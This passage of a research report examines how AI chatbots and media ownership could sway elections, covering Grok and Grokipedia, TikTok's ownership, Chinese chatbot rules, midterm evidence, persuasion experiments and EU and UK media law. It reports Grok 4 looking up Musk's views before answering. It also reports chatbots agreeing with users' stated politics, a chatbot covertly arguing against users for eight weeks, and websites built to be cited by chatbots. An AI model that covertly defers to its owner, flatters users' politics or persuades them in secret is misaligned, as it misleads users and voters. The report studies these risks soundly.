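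Publishing Grok's prompts proved to be an incomplete check. The programmer Simon Willison found that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared in the published prompts, which staff were updating by hand. Soon afterwards, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. Its prompt, reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), had recommended a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on loaded political questions. If xAI's explanation is right, a model can defer to its owner without being told to, and reading the prompt would not reveal this. xAI added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

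In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. Each scripted user mentioned a randomly assigned political identity during small talk, then asked for the system's position. On abortion, Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. The newer Grok 4.3 leaned more conservative than Grok 3 because it had stopped agreeing with liberal users while still agreeing with conservative ones. An audit that measured only the average position would have missed this change. Timoneda could not determine whether the change came from a decision at xAI or a side effect of training, because developers disclose too little.

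The competing systems did behave differently, as one would hope. Claude mostly declined to take a position on abortion, and Google's open model Gemma declined with every user. But OpenAI's GPT agreed with each user, so a conservative who doubted Grok and checked with GPT would have heard the same conclusion and learned little from the comparison.

### An encyclopedia with one author

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model writes. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates from each sentence whether the author supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies and 53% of Democrats' leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The average lean of the Democrats' biographies did not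 change.

Koch and Posztos argue that this isn't party favouritism. For 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, they compared the shift with a standard score of each politician's voting record, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

Grokipedia seems to write about politicians more as their own supporters would, moving very liberal ones left and conservative ones right. The 0.067 adds a rightward tilt, so a Republican with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while a Democrat at −0.5 moves only 0.05 to the left.

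They also looked for signs that the owner had helped his political allies. Musk's campaign group, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million in the 2024 and 2026 elections. The 27 Republicans in races where it spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out mild favouritism. The classifier also can't distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who only describes them at greater length.

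AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its slant could reach people who have never opened it, including users of rival chatbots. Nobody has measured what people came to believe after reading Grokipedia or using Grok, and the experiment on X's feed did not test the effects of either one.

### The Ellisons' television networks

The Ellison family, which made its fortune in computing, owns the largest new concentration of American media. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, which rents computing power to AI companies. In 2025 his son David's company, Skydance, bought Paramount, the owner of CBS, for $8 billion, of which Larry provided $6 billion. On 6 October 2026 Paramount completed its takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN and HBO, and the combined group took the name Skydance. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner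 Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, puts the price at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt.

Intervention at CBS is documented. Paramount paid Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit, and *Media Capture*, by the campaign group MediaJustice, describes the payment as a concession to win federal approval for the Skydance deal. Skydance promised the regulator a comprehensive review of CBS. Once in charge, David Ellison appointed a former think-tank head to review complaints of bias and made the opinion journalist Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News, as CJR's *The CEOs of Everything* (2025) recounts. These decisions changed who runs the newsroom. Finding out whether they changed what viewers hear would require a systematic comparison of CBS's coverage before and after, and any effect on votes would be harder to establish.

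Ellison appears to have shown restraint at CNN so far. He pledged to respect the network's editorial independence and kept its editor-in-chief, Mark Thompson, whom many of its journalists had feared losing. According to The Week's *What is the future of CNN under Skydance?*, commentators expect CNN to avoid offending Trump rather than become another Fox News. But Thompson and Weiss both report directly to David Ellison, according to TheWrap's *George Cheeks Cements Skydance TV Leadership Team*, so he can end the separation between the two newsrooms whenever he wants.

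Prat's upper limit on media power assumes an owner who cares only about politics and an audience that never leaves, and neither assumption fits well here. Skydance owes more than $80 billion and plans $6 billion of cuts over three years, according to Internazionale's *Il colosso di Hollywood* (2026), so losing viewers would hurt, although the family is rich enough to absorb some losses. Hundreds of thousands of people cancelled Washington Post subscriptions after its owner, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris. In September 2025 Disney suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel under pressure from the Trump administration and reinstated him six days later after a public outcry. Cancellation rates for Disney's two streaming services doubled that month, though some people may have cancelled for other reasons.

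The Ellisons don't control a leading chatbot. Supplying computers to an AI company is not known to give Oracle any say in how that company's models answer. The Ellisons are therefore mainly an example of control over television, unless they also control TikTok.

### Who controls TikTok's algorithm

About 43% of American adults under 30 say they regularly get news from TikTok, a larger share than for any other social media app, according to a Pew survey reported by Fortune (2025). A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app or face a ban. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the US service into a joint venture owned mostly by American investors. MediaJustice writes that Larry Ellison controls the service's algorithm, but the published terms divide control among several parties.

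| Party | Stake in the joint venture | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% | Stores US users' data and can audit the algorithm |
| Silver Lake and MGX, two investment firms | 15% each | Manage the investment jointly with Oracle |
| ByteDance | 19.9% | Owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture |
| The venture's own staff | – | Retrain the algorithm on US data, review its code and set moderation rules |

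Oracle owns less of the TikTok venture than ByteDance does. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can inspect the algorithm but can't change it alone or block updates based on ByteDance's technology.

The US government considers the venture independent. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal employees could have the app on their work phones, because the venture had an American majority on its board and was revising the algorithm. That opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), relies on a letter from the venture's general counsel. The opinion interprets a statute and did not involve an inspection of the software.

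Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, had argued the opposite to the venture's president in May, saying that the 2024 law ruled out any continuing cooperation on the algorithm and that a licence is continuing cooperation. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle once estimated that reviewing them would take three years. Even a complete review might not show whether a choice about what to promote was commercial or political. Markey also asked what the retraining covers, which seems the most important question because retraining on American data changes the patterns a system has learned but not necessarily the goals written into its code.

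Politico reported in October 2026 that the venture's staff still worked regularly with ByteDance teams on new features and moderation, and used ByteDance's messaging software. But menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) summarises Politico's report and stresses that it contains no evidence that Chinese authorities steer the recommendations. On the available evidence, the venture runs the algorithm day to day and ByteDance keeps some control over the underlying technology. The Ellisons have influence through Oracle, but nothing published shows that they can decide what users see.

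Within days of the deal, many users accused the new owners of censoring videos about Jeffrey Epstein, immigration raids and the shooting of a protester in Minneapolis. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* describes how eight academics tested this. They tracked public videos containing political keywords and, for comparison, words such as "recipe" and "Oscar". Posts of every kind fell almost to zero on 25 January and recovered about a day later, which fits TikTok's explanation that a server had failed. Views followed the same pattern.

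Political censorship should have hit political videos harder than recipes, so the comparison is convincing evidence against large-scale suppression that week. It could miss the removal of a few posts, or a bias against only the anti-Trump videos on a topic. It also doesn't cover the months since, when the retraining may have taken effect. The researchers warn that false accusations weaken the deterrent against real manipulation, since a company that everyone already believes guilty has little to lose by doing it.

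### China's rules for chatbots

China's government openly decides what chatbots may say. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should test that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a second set of acceptable ones. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model must give acceptable answers on politics rather than avoid the subject.

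Such rules may help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro was the model most favourable to China in the audits by Waight and colleagues, but those audits can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the training text.

ByteDance comes closest to combining an AI model and a media platform under government influence. It runs Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and Doubao, which had 157 million monthly users in late 2025 and was China's most used AI app, according to Fortune. Legis1 reports that a firm backed by the internet regulator owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds some of its licences, and that the stake comes with a board seat. People in China who doubt Doubao's answer can ask DeepSeek, but the same regulator oversees both companies, so competition between them offers little protection against government influence.

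The Chinese government's control is weaker abroad, because several Chinese companies let anyone download their models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But most users never see such a version, and retraining removes only what the people doing it think to look for.

A government may also influence a foreign company's chatbot without owning or licensing anything. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of the same questions asked in English. These figures don't show whether Google was worried about Russian law, misinformation in Russian, or something else.

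### Pressure from Washington

The US government has no comparable power over what chatbots tell the public, but it is a large customer. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as the main example of an ideology that developers should keep out. Companies can partly satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts or other specifications. The same month, Missouri's attorney general went further than the order by demanding documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about answers given to the public, because some chatbots had ranked Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism.

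A rule that exposed hidden prompts would help outsiders, but the effect of asking for neutrality depends on who judges it. If the officials who decide on contracts belong to the administration that a chatbot is describing, the company has a reason to make the chatbot's answers more favorable to them.

The order could affect ordinary users if developers found it simpler to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. Grok's two versions show that keeping them separate takes little work when the slant is in the prompt, though it would take more if the slant came from training. The companies show little sign of converging so far. More than a year after the order, the systems in Timoneda's experiment still handled abortion in several different ways. Nobody outside the companies can tell what any of them would have done without the order.

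### How few companies most people use

OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million active users of their AI products, though Timoneda notes that they measure activity differently. Their combined total is roughly 1.8 billion, with people who use both counted twice. The two companies' share would fall to half only if all other chatbots together had as many users. Meta could supply a large part of that number, because it can put its assistant in front of the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Outside China, then, OpenAI, Google and Meta probably account for most chatbot use. This estimate is rough because it counts a person who asks one question a month the same as someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day, and influence depends on attention.

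Grok, the chatbot with the best-documented steering, isn't among the three. But Google and Meta resemble Musk more than OpenAI does, because they own vast media channels as well as leading models. Google has both YouTube and its search engine.

By Prat's formula, a company that owns both AI models and other media could overturn a larger election lead than one that owns only a chatbot. Suppose that chatbots supply a tenth of a country's news and one company supplies half of that, so its attention share is 5%. At worst, its owner could overturn a lead of about 5 points (0.05 / 0.95). If the company also owns a video service and a search engine that supply another 15% of the news, its share is 20% and the lead is 25 points (0.20 / 0.80). If only a quarter of voters take the news at face value, these leads fall to about 1 point and 5 points. The shares are invented, and the result depends heavily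 on how much of their news people get from chatbots.

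## Chatbot use and the evidence from real elections

The assumption that chatbots supply a tenth of a country's news is generous. Surveys suggest that most people use chatbots for things other than news. There is also no clear sign that AI has changed the result of any election so far.

### Who gets news from chatbots

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and about a quarter of those users did so daily. That makes roughly one adult in eight a daily user. Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had reached 44% of adults, so one company's product reaches most Americans who use chatbots.

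Few Americans use chatbots for news. Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* describes an earlier survey in which 2% of adults often got news this way, 7% sometimes did and 75% never did. Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source* reports that when a big story breaks, 1% turn first to a chatbot and 36% to a news organisation they prefer.

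*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, finds that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Press Gazette notes that growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while use did not rise in Britain or the United States. Use is highest among the young, people who follow the news closely, and those on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). Many of the people a chatbot could reach with political news therefore already hold firm views.

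A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not free. Waight and colleagues found that models tend to describe governments more favourably in the languages of such countries, so some people may be checking official news against a system partly trained on it. Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

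*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the survey question. A larger share, 65%, say they at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search engines, which appear without users asking for them.

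### How campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms

Most of the visible money went to advertising. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads before the US midterm elections of November 2026, and over 90% of it supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In 2024 they spent about $50,000, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One ad showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won his race, and the Democrats won nationally by a landslide.

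These ads were a poor test of the technology used in the persuasion experiments, because a video can't answer an objection. Some campaigns came closer with text messaging. They gave language models approved material and let them hold thousands of text conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI to help voters feel that the campaign was listening, even though he dislikes the technology.

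Campaigns also tried to influence the chatbots that voters consult on their own. Run for Something, a group that recruits left-leaning candidates, built a tool called CampSight that shows candidates what chatbots tell voters about them, which was often almost nothing. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose office some chatbots did not identify as elected. He arranged profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race.

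Some methods are less open. Pravda.ru's *Network of 37 Websites Optimized for ChatGPT to Promote Democratic Candidates*, a Russian outlet's second-hand account of an NPR investigation, describes sites designed for chatbots to read, ten of which posed as local news. ChatGPT reportedly cited them in about half of NPR's test questions about congressional races, while Google's Gemini did not cite them. If the account is right, chatbots' answers are easiest to slant where there is little other reporting, as with state media in languages with few speakers. The citations don't show that any voter read or believed the answers.

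### Asking a chatbot for voting advice

Reporters who tested chatbots before the election found that they got voting facts wrong and sometimes recommended candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT very rarely recommended candidates. Between 31 October and 3 November, they had 160 users in five states with close Senate races send the same questions through their own accounts. AI judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both findings could be right, since the Princeton audit covered one chatbot and a fixed set of questions.

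The researchers sent each question to ChatGPT twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This small shift pulls Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so it would tend to reinforce loyalties rather than help either party nationally.

CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. ChatGPT now named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, most often a Democrat. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product, but none did afterwards. The later questions were in the past tense, which may explain part of the change. But the missing citations suggest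 that a company can quickly change a chatbot's political behaviour for all its users at once, in whichever direction it likes.

### The sceptical case

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) contrasts the strong laboratory results with what happened in practice. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and lost badly. One campaign that used AI to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Covert foreign campaigns mostly reached nobody. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if AI messages had been changing minds, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

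After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that party loyalty, social identity and economic circumstances shape votes far more than messages do, whether a person or an AI writes them. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which contact from campaigns had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections.

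Neither argument covers the situation that matters most for concentration of power, control by a single owner. Tadepalli sets aside AI systems that control a platform's recommendations, because he is asking whether the persuasion experiments are misleading. Simon and Altay limit their argument to countries with competitive elections. Whether their scepticism also applies to a single owner depends on why laboratory and field results differ.

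### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Unlike most voters, participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to talk to a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much difference this makes by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

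Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

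This is the best evidence available on the question, but the smaller estimate is imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero, or more than three times the estimate, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the range. The experiment also tested only one policy, and a chatbot that people use for recipes and homework has few chances to discuss economics. Its owner could instruct it to bring up politics itself, but that might annoy people into leaving.

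Scarce attention is a related explanation. Simon and Altay note that American campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 presidential race, so any new message competes with many others. Exposure alone doesn't produce persuasion either. In one experiment they cite, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had only small effects on turnout. Evidence about advertising applies only partly to chatbots, though, because people can scroll past an ad more easily than they can ignore the answer to a question they have just asked.

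Fading only partly explains the lack of visible effects in the midterms. Losing about two thirds of the effect within a month, as in the American election experiment, would greatly weaken the influence of a conversation held in spring. It would hardly weaken ads and texts sent in the last week of a campaign, yet those had no visible effect in the midterms either. A chatbot that somebody uses every day can also repeat its argument before the effect fades.

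### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

Some evidence suggests that they can. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models arguing for a theory raised belief in it about as much as models arguing against it lowered belief, but later corrections reversed the increase. Warnings from political rivals can also help. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct a misconception they held about economic policy. The warning made ChatGPT only 28% less persuasive. The same warning would also weaken a chatbot that was telling the truth.

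Rival campaigns' persuasion cancels out only if they are roughly equal in strength. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested their own ads. It was hard to predict which ads would work, so testing helped, but it mainly benefited campaigns with enough money to show the winning ads widely. In the midterms, one side bought over 90% of the AI advertising, so the other side's use of AI can't have hidden a large effect, though conventional advertising and an unpopular government could have.

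When one owner controls the media, voters don't hear competing messages. Costello and colleagues' corrections worked because they reached the same people who had heard the original claims, and warnings about bias require someone free to issue them. Russia's NTV shows how much a single independent channel can matter. Field studies in competitive democracies measure the effect of one more message on voters who already hear many others, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the other messages disappear. Even Kalla's participants, who spent eight weeks with a biased chatbot, could still read and watch whatever they liked.

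### Effects too small to see

The lack of a visible effect in the midterms rules out an AI advantage of many points, unless something equally large hid it, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Tadepalli's comparison with the polls can only detect an effect large enough to stand out from a polling error of about four points. Republicans might have done slightly worse still without their AI ads, but there is no way to observe that election.

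The expected effect is tiny under present conditions. Suppose that 10% of voters consult a chatbot with a consistent slant, that it moves their voting intentions by 4 points, which is roughly the American result in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), and that a third of the shift lasts until election day. The average then moves by

0.10 × 4 × 1/3 = 0.13 points

An experiment would need more than 2 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small in vote share. Even the Fox News effect was several times larger.

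The table repeats the calculation with different assumptions. In a two-candidate race, moving a share of the vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by twice that share.

| Situation | Voters reached | Shift among them, in points | Part that lasts | Change in vote share, in points | Lead it could overturn, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text messages, with the 1.7% reply rate | 1.7% | 4 | A third | 0.02 | 0.05 |
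| Chatbots that a tenth of voters consult | 10% | 4 | A third | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| One owner, daily use, slant only when politics comes up | 60% | 1 | All | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| One owner, daily use, slant as effective as an open argument | 60% | 4 | All | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Both situations with one owner assume that daily use keeps renewing the effect. The 1-point shift comes from Kalla's experiment, in which the chatbot always argued against the user's existing view. If half the public already agreed with the owner, only the other half could move toward the owner's view, and the shift would fall to 0.3 points. The 4-point shift rests on a much stronger assumption, that people in ordinary use would be as open to argument as volunteers are. By Prat's method, which uses the historical spread of US presidential margins, about 2% of elections are close enough for a 0.27-point lead to matter, 8% for a 1.2-point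 lead and 31% for a 4.8-point lead.

Even the most extreme scenario in the table falls far short of the landslides in Tegmark's story, but it covers only one election, and a chatbot's owner may have years to influence users. If Kalla's 1-point effect repeated in full every eight weeks, it would reach about 6.5 points among users after a year. That is probably too high, because Claude's influence in the quiz experiment weakened over repeated interactions. Simon and Altay point out that repeating a claim stops making it more believable when people distrust the source, but people who use chatbots for news tend to trust them, so this limit may matter less for those users.

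### Data that could settle the question

The most useful missing figure is how often people bring up politics with a chatbot, which the companies could count and publish without revealing anyone's conversations. If people do so once a month, a chatbot that slants its answers only when the user raises politics has few chances to persuade them. If they do so every day, the effect over a year may be larger than Kalla's eight-week study found.

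A longer version of his experiment would show whether small effects add up. Detecting a 1-point difference in vote choice among daily users would take about 39,000 people in each group, roughly 25 times his whole sample for a comparison of two groups. Researchers would have to follow them for a year or more, in several countries, and tell them afterwards what the chatbot had been doing. Some participants would also need to use a slanted search engine and social media feed alongside the slanted chatbot, to test the reply to sceptics that channels under one owner reinforce each other.

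Effects on votes are harder to study because a change to a chatbot usually reaches a whole country at once. If a company introduced a major change region by region and published the dates, outside researchers could compare regions with and without it, much as the Fox News and NTV studies compared areas with and without access to those channels.

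## Laws on media ownership, manipulation and political advertising

Companies are unlikely to volunteer figures that might show their chatbots swaying elections, so governments would have to demand the figures or guard against the danger without them. Merger rules limit who controls a channel, bans on manipulation limit how an AI system may persuade, platform rules cover feeds and search engines, and election law covers campaigns. Legislators wrote most of these rules for newspapers, television or online advertising, and the rules fit chatbots badly.

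### Who may own what

While ordinary merger review protects customers from high prices and weak competition, a media-plurality test assesses whether enough independent owners and views would remain after a deal to keep the public from depending on one owner.

Since August 2025 the European Union's Media Freedom Act has required every member state to have a test for media mergers. Authorities must consider how a merger would affect public opinion, the buyer's other businesses, how well editors are protected from the owner, and whether the outlet could survive without the deal. Few countries are ready, and *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (2026), from the CMPF, a research centre in Florence, lists nine of the 27 members as having no draft law in May 2026. In France, campaigners asked the highest administrative court to make the government act, but the court ruled that it could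 not do so.

In October 2025 Indamedia, a group reputed to be close to Hungary's government, bought the Hungarian business of the Swiss publisher Ringier, including the tabloid Blikk. No Hungarian authority assessed the effect on pluralism, so the European Board for Media Services, the EU body that brings together national regulators, issued its first formal opinion on 9 April 2026, three days before a parliamentary election. *Media Board opinion on the acquisition of Ringier Hungary by Indamedia* (Lacourt, 2026) reports that the Board found the deal put pluralism and editorial independence at risk. By then Indamedia had owned Blikk for five months, and the Board can only publish opinions. The European Commission could take a country that has no pluralism test for media mergers to court, but the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) expects that to take months or, more likely,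 years.

The Board declined to give an opinion on a Belgian deal because it considered the case essentially national. The deal left one group, Rossel, owning every French-language printed daily in the country, some of them jointly. Belgium had no compliant test, so its competition authority approved the deal with light conditions.

The Act covers any merger involving a media company or an online platform that gives access to media content, including social media. It is unclear whether this extends to chatbots, because EU law treats search engines and online platforms as separate categories, and in August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

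In Britain, the culture secretary, a government minister, can order the media regulator, Ofcom, and the competition authority to examine a media merger, and can block it after a fuller inquiry. A 2025 order extended these powers from newspapers to online news. However, the UK government's *Consultation on updating the media mergers regime* explains that social networks and news aggregators remain exempt because they neither commission the news they carry nor make the original decision to publish it. A chatbot that summarises other people's reporting would probably be exempt for the same reason.

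In November 2023 the culture secretary ordered a review of a bid for the Telegraph newspapers by RedBird IMI, a venture majority-owned by an Abu Dhabi fund. Ofcom examined whether the buyers would have the incentive and the ability to influence the papers. RedBird IMI withdrew in 2024, after the government banned foreign states from owning newspapers. Ofcom's report, published only in October 2026, found that the deal might have worked against free expression and accurate news, according to LBC's *Telegraph takeover by UAE-backed group would have risked press freedom*. The fund objects that Ofcom judged it on its origin and ignored its conduct, according to *Abu Dhabi's IMI rejects UK Ofcom report into Telegraph bid* (2026) in The National, a newspaper the fund owns. A test based on incentive and ability can block an owner before any slant appears, but it will sometimes block one who would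 have behaved well.

The United States has no plurality test. Its Federal Communications Commission must approve transfers of broadcast licences and limits how many stations one company may own. Its approval power gave it leverage over Skydance's purchase of CBS, which holds such licences, but much less over the purchase of CNN, a cable channel. It has no comparable power over websites or chatbots.

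The table shows how these systems would probably treat five ways of building an AI and media group. It leaves out ordinary competition law, which could apply to any of the four purchases.

| What a chatbot company does | EU plurality test | UK plurality test | US broadcast licence review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a newspaper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buys a television network with broadcast licences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
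| Buys a social network that carries news | Yes | No | No |
| Buys another chatbot company | Probably not | No | No |
| Comes to dominate without buying anything | No | No | No |

The last row matters most, because the most popular chatbots gained their users mainly through growth rather than through mergers. Musk's AI company bought X in March 2025, before the EU test took effect. The test might not cover such a deal even now, because EU merger law applies to changes of control and Musk already controlled both companies.

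German broadcasting law has long presumed that a television company with 30% of the annual audience has dominant power over opinion, even if it reached that share through growth alone. By Prat's formula, an owner with a 30% share of attention could overturn an election lead of up to 43 points in the worst case, or up to 8 points if only a quarter of voters took the news at face value. To apply such a limit to chatbots, regulators would have to measure how much of people's news comes from chatbots, which is harder than counting television viewers.

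### Manipulation that causes harm

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

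The harm condition makes the ban hard to apply to politics. The Act's preamble explains significant harm mainly in terms of health and financial interests, and a chatbot that persuades someone to back another candidate doesn't obviously damage either. A regulator could argue that the government elected as a result would harm a minority, but would have to show that this was likely. The condition about technique is also hard to meet, because an owner could slant a chatbot's answers by leaving out information, without making any of them false.

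The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls enforcement highly fragmented and decentralised. The only evidence found on enforcement in practice is weak. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices by mid-2026. An amendment adopted in July 2026 added a ban aimed at AI-made sexual images, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, but nothing on political manipulation. It also delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027. These include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, and their developers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties would not apply to a general-purpose chatbot unless its developer intended it to influence elections or how people vote.

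The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing the concern. It names "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The term covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The duty applies before any harm has occurred, and the definition would cover the intensive campaigns aimed at individual lawmakers that worry 80,000 Hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter that contains this risk, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges developers to assess such risks, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

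However, the developer carries out the assessment. That is reasonable when the danger comes from customers, such as the operators who used Claude to run fake accounts. But a developer that wanted to slant its own chatbot would be reporting on itself, and it could change the system prompt between reports.

### Feeds and search engines

Under the Digital Services Act, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess at least once a year how their design could harm civic discourse and elections, among other things. They must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

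The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the first AI assistant to be designated (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

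Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA duties attach to the search function, whose 159.1 million monthly users in the EU are only part of ChatGPT's audience. It isn't settled how far the duties extend to answers ChatGPT gives without searching. Most users probably don't notice whether ChatGPT has searched, and a slant acquired in training could appear in both kinds of answer.

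Two of the Act's provisions could produce evidence that is now missing. The Act is the only one of these laws that directly addresses whether a system influences audiences in several languages, because its risk assessments must take regional and linguistic differences into account. OpenAI may therefore have to examine whether ChatGPT describes the Hungarian government differently in Hungarian and in English. Vetted researchers can also demand data to study these risks, which could include data on how often European users bring up politics. Neither provision guarantees good evidence, since the company writes the assessment and can dispute requests for data.

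In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the election duty, over its handling of risks to Romania's presidential election. A year later it issued the first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. None of X's breaches involved political slant, and they are easier to prove than damage to civic discourse because the Commission can check, for example, whether researchers got the data.

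### Political advertising and fake videos

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label naming its sponsor and a notice showing what it cost, which vote it concerns and how the sponsor targeted it. Online advertisers may use personal data only if people provided it themselves and agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by political opinion, ethnicity or religion. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy advertisements in the three months before a vote. National authorities enforce the rules.

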